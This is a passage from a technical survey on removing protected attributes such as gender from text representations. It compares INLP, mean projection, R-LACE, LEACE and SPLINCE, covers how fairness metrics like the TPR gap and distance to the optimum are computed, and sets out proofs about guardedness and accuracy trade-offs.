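Mean projection makes the same edit as INLP, but it removes the direction of the difference in group means, *d*, instead of the direction of a classifier's weights. One projection is enough for two groups. INLP usually needs more because a classifier's weights rarely point exactly along *d*. The support vector machines that Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used depend heavily on the points near the boundary between the groups, so removing the direction of their weights can leave the group means far apart.

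On GloVe vectors for male, female and neutral words, mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.18%, where chance is 33.3%. INLP took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

INLP's additional rounds also disturb the rest of the space. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked up the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and found that 35 rounds of INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours, compared with 8 for mean projection. INLP also raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of that gain came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender, since mean projection followed by 34 random projections raised the correlation to 0.478 on average.

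For each of the 28 occupations in Bios, the team removed the direction between the mean representation of its male biographies and that of its female ones. They compared this with INLP on vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, and on averaged FastText word vectors. The TPR gap here combines all 28 occupations.

| Representation | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy | TPR gap before | TPR gap after |
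|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | INLP | Up to 300 | 74.7% | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| BERT | Mean projection | Up to 28 | 75.2% | 0.153 | 0.087 |
| FastText | INLP | Up to 150 | 73.6% | 0.172 | 0.103 |
| FastText | Mean projection | Up to 28 | 75.6% | 0.172 | 0.092 |

INLP left a smaller gap than mean projection on BERT and a larger one on FastText. Neither difference means much, because INLP's own results vary by more. *Null It Out* reports an INLP gap of 0.095 on BERT, 0.030 more than in this comparison, while the two methods differ by only 0.022. Mean projection's clear advantage is that it achieves similar fairness while removing far fewer directions.

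### R-LACE

INLP removes one classifier's direction and then starts again. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead choose the whole projection at once, by solving a minimax game:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\; g(\theta^{\top} P h_n)\big)$$

θ contains the weights of a linear predictor, *g* turns its weighted sum into a prediction, and ℓ is the loss. $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of projections that remove *k* directions. The predictor's weights minimise the loss while the projection maximises it. This resembles adversarial training, except that the encoder stays fixed. Developers should use the smallest *k* that raises the loss to its maximum, to limit the damage to the vectors.

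If the predictor is a linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the covariance between *h* and *z*. For two groups, this direction is parallel to the difference in means, so the solution is again mean projection.

For logistic regression there is no such formula. Gradient methods are also hard to apply, because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection. R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) therefore enlarges the set of allowed matrices to include all such averages. It alternates between a gradient step for the predictor and one for the matrix, and after each matrix step it moves the matrix to the nearest point in the enlarged set. When Belrose and colleagues tested R-LACE on BERT vectors, it reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to slightly above chance.

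### LEACE

Many edits make the group means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least. Belrose and colleagues derived a formula for it, so it needs no iterative training, and in their tests it was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\, P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}\, W\,\big(h - \mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

The terms apply from right to left:

- $h - \mathbb{E}[h]$ is the vector minus the average vector over all texts.
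- $W = (\Sigma_{hh}^{1/2})^{+}$ is a whitening matrix, where $\Sigma_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of *h*. It rescales the space so that the numbers in the vector are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The sign $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if there is one.
- $\Sigma_{hz}$ contains the covariance of each number in *h* with the attribute.
- $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions that vary with the attribute. For two groups, there is at most one such direction.
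- $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening.

These steps isolate the part of *h* that is linearly related to the attribute, and LEACE subtracts it from the original vector.

INLP, mean projection and R-LACE use orthogonal projections, which move each point perpendicularly onto a flattened space. This is the shortest way to reach that particular space, but linear guarding determines only which directions must be removed and leaves open which space the points land in. LEACE chooses a better space by using the correlations within *h* to fill in part of what it removes. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other edit of this kind achieves linear guarding with a smaller expected squared change, even if some directions are weighted more heavily than others when measuring the change.

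### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The attribute is +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the other half, and the group means are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). The covariance matrix over all texts is

$$\Sigma_{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The overall mean is (0, 0). Only $x_1$ differs between the groups on average, and its covariance with the attribute is 0.5, so $\Sigma_{hz} = (0.5, 0)$.

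The line joining the two means is the $x_1$ axis, so mean projection sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. Each point moves by $x_1$, so the expected squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

For LEACE, the whitening matrix and its inverse are

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{+} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

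and $W\Sigma_{hz}$ points in the direction (2, −1). Take the point (3, 1). Whitening turns it into $(5, 0)/\sqrt5$, the part of this along (2, −1) is $(4, -2)/\sqrt5$, and reversing the whitening gives (2, 0). Subtracting that from the original leaves (1, 1). The same calculation sends any point $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$. Each point moves by $x_1 - x_2$, so the expected squared change is $2 + 1 - 2 \times 1 = 1$.

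Both methods make the group means equal. Because $x_2$ averages zero in each group, both means become (0, 0) whether the first coordinate is set to 0 or to $x_2$. LEACE changes the representations half as much because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, and it replaces $x_1$ with the best linear estimate of $x_1$ from $x_2$ rather than with 0.

INLP does worst here. If its first classifier is a least-squares regression, the weights point along (1, −1), and removing that direction replaces both numbers with their average. The group means are then (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25), which still differ. A second round removes the only remaining direction, so every text ends up at (0, 0), which leaves no information for the main task. The expected squared change is 3.

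The choice of projection matters in real language models too. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or verb, from every layer of several models. They worked from the first layer to the last because editing one layer changes the next layer's input. For the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LEACE raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal method, which for two groups is the same as mean projection, raised it to 3.24. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

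An oblique projection can also lengthen vectors, which made the models' calculations break down in some layers. The team solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

### SPLINCE

LEACE does not consider the task label, so it can weaken information that the classifier needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with SPLINCE (Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation). Its matrix *P* has to meet two conditions:

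$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}$$

SPLINCE applies a matrix that removes all covariance between the representations and the protected attribute while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both conditions, it uses the one that changes the representations least.

For an attribute with two groups, mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all have the same form, apart from a constant shift:

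$$r(h) = h - \big(a \cdot (h - \mathbb{E}[h])\big)\, d, \qquad a \cdot d = 1$$

Every point moves parallel to *d*, the difference in means, and *a* determines how far. The condition $a \cdot d = 1$ makes the two means equal. SPLINCE also requires $a \cdot \Sigma_{hy} = 0$, so that the distance a point moves has no covariance with the task label.

To continue the example, suppose the task label has a covariance of 0.75 with $x_1$ and 0.5 with $x_2$:

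| Method | $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes | Expected squared change | Covariance with task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | $(0, x_2)$ | 2 | (0, 0.5) |
| LEACE | $(x_2, x_2)$ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SPLINCE | $(1.5x_2, x_2)$ | 1.25 | (0.75, 0.5) |

SPLINCE restores the original covariance with a slightly larger edit. But all three results contain only $x_2$, so a new linear classifier can make the same predictions from any of them by adjusting its weights. Holstege and colleagues show that this holds generally for LEACE and SPLINCE when the classifier is retrained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The choice between them therefore matters when the classifier is not retrained, or when it is retrained with regularisation, which favours features with a larger scale.

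SPLINCE needs both task labels and attribute labels to compute the edit. It also has no solution if the covariance with the task label points along the difference in means. In the example, if the task label varied only with $x_1$, erasing the attribute would also erase the task information, because both would lie in the same direction.

### Keeping or retraining the classifier

Once the vectors have changed, a developer can keep the old classifier or train a new one on the edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues tried both on Bios with BERT:

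| Bios classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, same classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, retrained classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining recovered less than half of the lost accuracy and undid about two-thirds of the improvement in fairness. Fairness can worsen because the means for men and women, though equal across the whole dataset, can still differ within an occupation, and a new classifier can learn to use that difference.

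Keeping the old classifier can reduce accuracy far more than it did here. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied LEACE to the last hidden layer of finished classifiers, using a fifth of the training data to compute the edit. On Moji, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.3%. On a two-occupation version of Bios in which occupation and gender are strongly associated, it fell from 96.7% to 60.5%. With an association that strong, the difference between the two genders' mean representations probably lay largely along the direction separating the two occupations, so erasing gender also erased much of the information needed to tell the occupations apart.

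To remedy this, they computed each prediction with and without LEACE and used the LEACE prediction only where the two differed by more than a threshold they chose on validation data. This brought accuracy on the two-occupation data back up to 92.0%.

The guarantee has limits that developers need to check for. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the means are exactly equal only in the sample used to compute the edit. A linear attacker trained on that sample is bound to fail, so its failure doesn't show whether the edit works on new texts. They also propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each task label. None of these methods guards against nonlinear attackers, so researchers such as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, are developing nonlinear forms of erasure.

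## How a debiasing method is scored

Comparisons of debiasing methods usually report how accurate each model is, how much its representations leak the protected attribute, and how equally its predictions treat different groups. Researchers measure leakage and equal treatment in several ways, and a method that ranks first on one measure can rank last on another.

### Attacker accuracy

An attacker's accuracy is the usual measure of leakage, but it means little without the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group.

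Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, turned the self-descriptions of Stack Overflow users into vectors with BERT and trained attackers on the vectors. The attackers could tell whether a user had a high or low reputation on the site 67.4% of the time, and which of five countries the user came from 51.0% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on reputation, because the two groups were the same size, and 34.5% on country, by always choosing the one with the most test examples. The attackers therefore beat guessing by almost the same amount on both, 17.4 points for reputation and 16.5 for country.

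The attacker must be a new classifier, because defeating an adversary or INLP's own classifiers does not show that other classifiers will fail. It must also be tested on texts it has not seen, because a large enough attacker can memorise the attribute of every training text. Shao and colleagues also keep all of a user's posts together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise an attacker could recognise the user from posts in the training data without finding any general trace of the attribute. The texts used to compute an erasure edit should be separate as well.

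In their study of representational fairness, Shen and colleagues attacked every model with the same type of neural network. They treated the results as lower bounds on leakage because a stronger attacker might recover more. In their preliminary tests, nonlinear attackers recovered more than linear ones, so a comparison that uses only linear attackers makes linear erasure methods such as INLP look more effective than they are.

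Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the attribute is to learn. Some researchers therefore also report the minimum description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to send the attribute labels to someone who already has the vectors. If an attacker can learn the attribute from a few examples, the description is short. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports both measures for Bios, where guessing gives 53.5% accuracy. Its method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions similar, whereas LEACE equalises only their means. FaRM and KRaM are earlier nonlinear methods.

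| Bios vectors | Attacker accuracy | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 99.4% | 2.7 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 236.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 211.8 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (50 dimensions kept) | 54.1% | 193.5 |

Low accuracy and a long description both indicate good erasure, yet the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders.

### Fairness criteria for predictions

Some training methods aim for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. To define these criteria exactly, write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label, *k* for any one label, and *a* and *b* for two groups. Demographic parity then requires:

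$$P(\hat{y}=k \mid z=a) = P(\hat{y}=k \mid z=b)$$

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat{y}=k \mid y=k,\, z=a) = P(\hat{y}=k \mid y=k,\, z=b)$$

Equalised odds adds equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat{y}=k \mid y\neq k,\, z=a) = P(\hat{y}=k \mid y\neq k,\, z=b)$$

Suppose a model looks for surgeons among 200 men, of whom 100 are surgeons, and 200 women, of whom 20 are surgeons:

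| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Others labelled "surgeon" | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Everyone labelled "surgeon" | 90 of 200 (45%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |
| "Surgeon" labels that are correct | 80 of 90 (89%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The model satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalised odds and demographic parity. It also violates sufficiency, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable for each group.

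A perfect model would label 50% of the men and 10% of the women as surgeons. It would satisfy every criterion except demographic parity. Demographic parity therefore conflicts with accuracy whenever the groups differ in their true labels. Equal opportunity avoids this conflict by taking the true labels as given, including any effect that past discrimination had on who became a surgeon.

If a task has only two labels, equal true positive rates for both labels also guarantee equalised odds, because the false positive rate for "happy" is one minus the true positive rate for "sad". This does not hold for the 28 occupations in Bios. A model could label 80% of surgeons of each gender correctly but mislabel the remaining men as physicians and the remaining women as nurses, and the equal opportunity score would not reflect the difference.

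### The TPR gap and its average

Most studies on Moji and Bios test for equal opportunity. They combine the TPR gaps for the *K* labels by root mean square:

$$\text{GAP}_k = \left|\text{TPR}_{a,k} - \text{TPR}_{b,k}\right|, \qquad \text{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\text{GAP}_k^2}$$

The fairness score is 1 − GAP, often given as a percentage. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, which can change which model wins:

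| | Gap in class 1 | Gap in class 2 | Mean | Root mean square | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.900 |
| Model B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.113 | 0.887 |

Model B has the smaller gap on average, but model A has the better fairness score. The better choice depends on whether one large disparity is worse than two moderate ones.

Both averages count every label equally, however rare, which makes the score noisy. For example, *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) uses a version of Bios with four groups, defined by gender and whether the person comes from a wealthy country. Its training data include 221 rappers, about a tenth of them women. At that rate, the test data would contain eight or nine female rappers, and labelling one more of them correctly would raise their true positive rate by more than 11 points.

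One INLP model had a fairness score of 62.4% on the test set but 54.4% on the development set, although its accuracy was nearly the same (81.4% and 80.3%). The development set is less than half as large, which probably explains much of the difference. Random errors are larger in small groups, and because the measured gap between groups cannot be negative, these errors tend to increase it.

### Twelve ways to combine the numbers

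*Fair Enough* also surveys how researchers reduce a table of results, with one row per label and one column per group, to a single number. They usually combine the groups within each label, then combine the labels. Han and colleagues found nine rules in use for the first step and three for the second, which gives 27 possible pairs even if every researcher measures true positive rates.

Some rules for combining results across groups use each group's score, usually to find the worst-off group, while others use the gaps or ratios between scores. Gaps and ratios can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a model has true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.80 for two groups in one occupation, and 0.20 and 0.10 in another. The gap is 0.10 in both, but the lower rate is 89% of the higher one in the first occupation and 50% in the second. A common rule of thumb requires at least 80%, so only the first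 occupation would pass.

Most of the remaining differences come down to one parameter, *p*, in the generalised mean:

$$M_p(v_1,\ldots,v_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and with *p* = 2 it is the root mean square. The result approaches the largest value as *p* grows and the smallest as *p* becomes very negative. In the example above, model B ranks ahead of model A only if *p* is below about 1.5. A public competition on detecting toxic comments used *p* = −5 on the groups' scores, which gave most weight to the groups on which a model performed worst.

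Han and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the purpose. Raw scores suit a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group, gaps suit absolute differences between groups, and ratios suit relative ones. They also propose a checklist of what to report:

- the size of each part of the dataset and how labels and attributes are jointly distributed in it
- the performance metric, such as true positive rate
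- whether the calculation uses scores, gaps or ratios
- the rule for combining groups, with a reason
- the rule for combining labels, with a reason

They also suggest publishing a confusion matrix for each group, which counts how often the model gave each label to texts of each true label. For Bios with four groups, this takes 4 × 28² = 3,136 numbers, from which anyone can calculate all the criteria above. Without these counts, authors could pick a flattering formula after seeing the results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that changing only the evaluation method can greatly alter a model's fairness score.

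### Trade-off curves and distance to the optimum

Almost every debiasing method has a setting that controls its strength, such as λ in adversarial training or the number of rounds in INLP. Stronger debiasing usually gives a better fairness score and lower accuracy. Training a model at each strength and plotting accuracy against fairness gives a trade-off curve. Researchers normally keep only the Pareto frontier, the models for which no other model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

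If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better by these two measures. When the curves cross, as they often do, each method is better over part of the range.

Distance to the optimum (DTO) reduces a single model to one number, its straight-line distance from 100% accuracy and 100% fairness. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the undebiased Moji model had an accuracy of 72.3% and a fairness score of 61.2%:

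$$\text{DTO} = \sqrt{(100-72.3)^2 + (100-61.2)^2} = \sqrt{767.3 + 1505.4} = 47.7$$

A model that beats another on both measures always has a lower DTO. When each model is better on one measure, DTO weights accuracy and fairness equally, so a model with 80% accuracy and 60% fairness ties with one that has 60% accuracy and 80% fairness. An employer screening applicants and a company sorting film reviews are unlikely to value accuracy and fairness equally.

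The location of the optimum matters too. Leteno and colleagues measure from the best accuracy and the best fairness score that any method in the comparison achieved. Suppose these were 80% and 92%:

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO from (100, 100) | DTO from (80, 92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78% | 80% | 29.7 | 12.2 |
| D | 70% | 90% | 31.6 | 10.2 |

Model C scores better under one calculation and model D under the other. When DTO is measured from the best achieved values, adding a method to the comparison can also change the DTO of all the others.

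### Which point on the curve?

Before calculating DTO, researchers have to choose one model from each method's curve. Han and colleagues found that earlier studies had chosen by lowest loss, by highest accuracy, by looking at the plot, by best fairness above some minimum accuracy, or by lowest DTO. Some studies mix rules. For example, *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) used DTO to decide when to stop training and to compare methods, but selected each method's best model relative to the undebiased model's results.

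To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues applied seven selection rules to the same set of existing models, trained with INLP and three forms of adversarial training. They chose each model on the development set and calculated its DTO on the test set. In the table, lower is better except in the last row, and bold marks the best method.

| Rule for choosing the model | INLP | Single adversary | Diverse adversaries | Adversary that also sees the task label |
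|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
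| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| *No choice: area under the curve (higher is better)* | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

Every method ranks first under at least one selection rule. INLP ranks first when models are chosen by accuracy alone, but this result is the least informative because that rule favours models that debiasing has barely changed. The four models chosen this way were all 81.3% to 81.5% accurate, and INLP's happened to have a slightly better fairness score, 62.4% against 58.6% to 59.5% for the others.

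Choosing a model by fairness alone has the opposite problem, because it can favor a model with low accuracy. The INLP model chosen this way had a perfect fairness score on the test set but was only 29.8% accurate. Since professors made up 29.9% of the training biographies, it had probably come to label everyone a professor, which treats all groups equally but makes the classifier useless. The adversary that sees the task label fell from first place to third under the same rule, with 99.0% fairness and 37.9% accuracy.

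### The area under the curve

Han and colleagues score the whole trade-off curve by the area under it, so nobody has to choose a model first. A larger area means less space between the curve and the ideal corner of the plot, so a method scores higher if it does well at many debiasing strengths.

By this measure, diverse adversaries came first with 44.5, ahead of the adversary that sees the task label with 44.0. Choosing each method's model by DTO had ranked these two the other way around. The single adversary stayed third and INLP last. Han and colleagues conclude that diverse adversaries are slightly better on this dataset, but the difference is small and they give no margin of error for the areas. The accuracy of the adversarial models chosen by DTO had a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs.

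The area also includes debiasing strengths that no one would use, such as those that leave a model 40% accurate. A method can therefore have the largest total area and still not be the best choice for a developer who will accept losing only two points of accuracy. To address this, Han and colleagues offer a partial version, which counts only the region above a minimum accuracy or fairness score.

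*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that change training, found that the results of adversarial debiasing were scattered across the plot and did not form a consistent curve. If researchers keep only the frontier of such scattered results, running a method more times improves its score, because some runs will do well by luck.

### Shared software

Differences in code and tuning also make methods harder to compare, and the *fairlib* library aims to reduce them. It runs all its methods on the same data splits, calculates the same metrics for each and saves every configuration so others can repeat the experiment. Of its 14 debiasing methods, four rebalance the data, eight act during training and two adjust a finished model. Setting a method's strength to zero reproduces the model without debiasing, which gives every curve the same starting point. Users can pick models by DTO or by a minimum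 accuracy or fairness score, or plot the whole frontier.

When Shen and colleagues reran eight methods in *fairlib*, four of them (the single adversary, diverse adversaries, FairBatch and INLP) did better than in their original papers, which they credit to better tuning and model selection. A new method can appear to beat an old one only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) reports that tuning can make different debiasing techniques perform about equally well.

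The library covers classification and assumes that the training texts have attribute labels. *FairLMs* (2026) is a newer library for language models.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies follow these recommendations only in part. Leteno and colleagues (2025) report accuracy, fairness score, DTO and leakage, and, like Shen and colleagues, they tune their method by DTO on validation data. But they took most of the rival methods' results from earlier papers, so the methods were not all tuned the same way.

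Saillenfest and Lemberger retrained the rival methods themselves and averaged accuracies over five runs. They show LEOPARD at several strengths, but FaRM and KRaM at one strength each. The DTO column below follows from their results for Bios:

| Bios classifier | Accuracy | TPR gap | DTO from (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 79.5% | 0.156 | 25.8 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 | 45.0 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 0.065 | 49.0 |
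| LEACE, then LEOPARD (350 dimensions kept) | 72.7% | 0.104 | 29.2 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD (50 dimensions kept) | 54.1% | 0.082 | 46.6 |

With 350 dimensions, LEOPARD looks far better than the other methods, but it also debiases less strongly. With 50 dimensions, it is slightly worse than FaRM on both accuracy and the gap. Without results for milder versions of FaRM and KRaM, one can't tell whether LEOPARD is a better method or just has a better setting. The classifier with no erasure has the lowest DTO, because erasure lowered accuracy by more points than it improved fairness.

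Shao and colleagues come closest to the checklist. They publish the size of every group in every split, explain how they combine groups and labels, and estimate uncertainty by resampling the test set. But their main table compares methods at different strengths. Their own method, H-SAL, removes 50 directions, while SAL, which it extends, removes only as many as the attribute has groups. For the country attribute on Stack Overflow, averaged over three language models, H-SAL has a smaller TPR gap than SAL (2.0 points against 3.4) but lower accuracy (65.1% against 66.8%). On DTO, where lower is better, SAL scores 33.4, the model with no erasure 34.6, and H-SAL 35.0. An appendix compares the two methods with 50 directions each, although SAL's extra directions then have no connection to the attribute.

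Other studies use different measures. *FairNVT* measures fairness on Bios by demographic parity, which readers cannot convert into a TPR gap. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) plots whole frontiers on four datasets that include census records. Leteno, Saillenfest, Shao and their colleagues do not list the area under the curve among their metrics.

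## Proofs of what removing an attribute can and cannot achieve

A model can hide a protected attribute well and still treat groups unequally, or treat them equally while revealing the attribute. Several proofs show when hiding the attribute guarantees fair predictions and how much accuracy the model loses. Both depend largely on how strongly the task label is associated with the attribute, so they differ between Moji's skewed training tweets and its balanced test tweets.

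### From a guarded representation to fair predictions

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Elazar and Goldberg argue that a representation guarded against all classifiers, linear or not, guarantees demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. They assume balanced data, in which each combination of label and group makes up a quarter of the texts.

Demographic parity follows if no classifier can predict the group from *h* better than the chance rate of 50%. If some value of *h* were more likely to come from one group, a classifier could predict that group for that value and beat chance. So *h* must be independent of the group, and so must any prediction computed from *h*.

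This argument holds only when the groups are the same size. Suppose 90% of texts come from one group and, given *h*, the probability of coming from that group is 80% for half of the texts and 100% for the other half. No classifier using *h* can be more accurate than always guessing the larger group, even though *h* contains information about group membership.

For equalised odds, the proof starts from the share of a group's tweets that the classifier labels happy. This share depends on the group's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR):

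$$P(\hat{y}=\text{happy} \mid z) = P(\text{happy} \mid z)\,\text{TPR}_z + P(\text{sad} \mid z)\,\text{FPR}_z$$

Demographic parity makes this share the same for both groups. Elazar and Goldberg then replace $P(\text{happy} \mid z)$ with the overall share of happy tweets, 0.5. That is correct on balanced data, but it fails on Moji's training mix, where 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets are happy. There, demographic parity means

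$$0.8\,\text{TPR}_{\text{AAE}} + 0.2\,\text{FPR}_{\text{AAE}} = 0.2\,\text{TPR}_{\text{SAE}} + 0.8\,\text{FPR}_{\text{SAE}}$$

If both groups also had the same true-positive and false-positive rates, this would reduce to $0.6\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = 0$. The classifier would have to label sad and happy tweets as happy at the same rate. So on skewed data, only a useless classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses this conflict starting from each criterion in turn.

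The proof also has a gap on balanced data. There, demographic parity shows only that TPR + FPR is the same for both groups, but Elazar and Goldberg conclude that each rate is the same. Suppose *h* is a single number, 0 or 1, and the classifier labels a tweet happy if it is 1:

| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Happy tweets with *h* = 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Sad tweets with *h* = 1 | 10% | 30% |
| All tweets with *h* = 1 | 50% | 50% |

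*h* is independent of dialect overall, but the true positive rates still differ by 20 points. The appendix therefore proves only demographic parity. Equalised odds would follow if *h* were also independent of dialect within each sentiment, that is, if there were no conditional leakage.

### The accuracy cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity forces errors whenever the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is the one of interest, such as "happy". For a task with two labels, any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has error rates of at least

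$$\text{Err}_a + \text{Err}_b \ge \big|P(y=1 \mid z=a) - P(y=1 \mid z=b)\big|$$

On Moji's training mix, the right-hand side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose the classifier labels the same share *s* of each group's tweets happy. Since 80% of AAE tweets are happy, its error rate on them is at least |0.8 − *s*|. Since 20% of SAE tweets are happy, its error rate on those is at least |*s* − 0.2|. The two error rates add up to at least 0.6 for any *s*.

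At least one group therefore has an error rate of 30% or more. Because the two dialects are equally common, overall accuracy cannot exceed 70%. A classifier could reach this limit by labelling half of each group's tweets happy and making only the mistakes that this requires.

Partial debiasing costs less. If the shares labelled happy differ by 0.2, the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Zhao and Gordon prove a similar bound for representations, which also limits how badly an attacker can do. With groups of equal size, if the best possible attacker has an accuracy of *A*, then

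$$\text{Err}_a + \text{Err}_b \ge \big|P(y=1 \mid z=a) - P(y=1 \mid z=b)\big| - (2A - 1)$$

On Moji's training mix, an attacker can predict the protected attribute with at least 80% accuracy from the representation of a perfect sentiment classifier. If the best attacker reached only 60%, the classifier's error rates on the two protected groups would add up to at least 0.4.

These limits apply to every technique, but real classifiers may already make more errors than the theorem requires. Zhao and Gordon trained an adversary on census records to hide gender from a model that predicts high incomes. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.197. Without debiasing, the model's error rates already added up to 0.275.

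With the strongest adversary, the gap in predicted high incomes fell from 0.189 to 0.028, and the sum of the error rates rose to 0.360. A weaker adversary reduced the gap almost as much, to 0.032, but the sum rose only to 0.295. These results are consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not imply either increase.

Zhao and Gordon also proved that making the groups' representations similar limits the difference between their error rates, provided that the labels contain little noise and the same decision rule works well for both groups. On the census records, though, this difference only fell from 0.115 before debiasing to 0.112 with the strongest adversary.

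The lower bound does not apply to equal opportunity, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. It is also zero on Moji's test set, because Han and colleagues keep that set balanced and both groups have a base rate of 50%. A method can therefore lose accuracy on data distributed like the training set without losing any on the benchmark's test set.

### When predictions reveal a linearly guarded attribute

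Linear erasure gives a weaker guarantee than full guarding, because it only prevents linear attackers from finding gender in *h*. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier on top of *h* won't reveal gender through its predictions if it has two labels. With more than two labels, it can.

A linear classifier with two labels divides the vectors with a straight boundary. An attacker who sees only its predictions can at best guess one group on one side and the other group on the other side. This guess is itself a linear classification of *h*, so if no linear classifier can predict the group from *h* better than chance, the attacker cannot either.

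Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version for accuracy. If the groups are the same size and no linear classifier predicts the attribute with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the shares of the two groups that receive any given label differ by at most 2ε. If ε is two percentage points, the classifier might label 50% of one group happy and 46% of the other. The bound holds even if label and attribute are strongly associated.

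With more than two labels, the classifier computes a linear score for each label and chooses the highest. Choosing the highest is not a linear step, and it can expose information that a linear attacker cannot reach. Suppose the vectors form four equally large clusters, and each label's weights are the coordinates of one cluster's centre:

| Cluster centre | Group | Score for surgeon | Score for nurse | Score for rapper | Score for dietitian |
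|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Men | **2** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | Women | 0 | **2** | 0 | −2 |
| (−1, −1) | Men | −2 | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| (1, −1) | Women | 0 | −2 | 0 | **2** |

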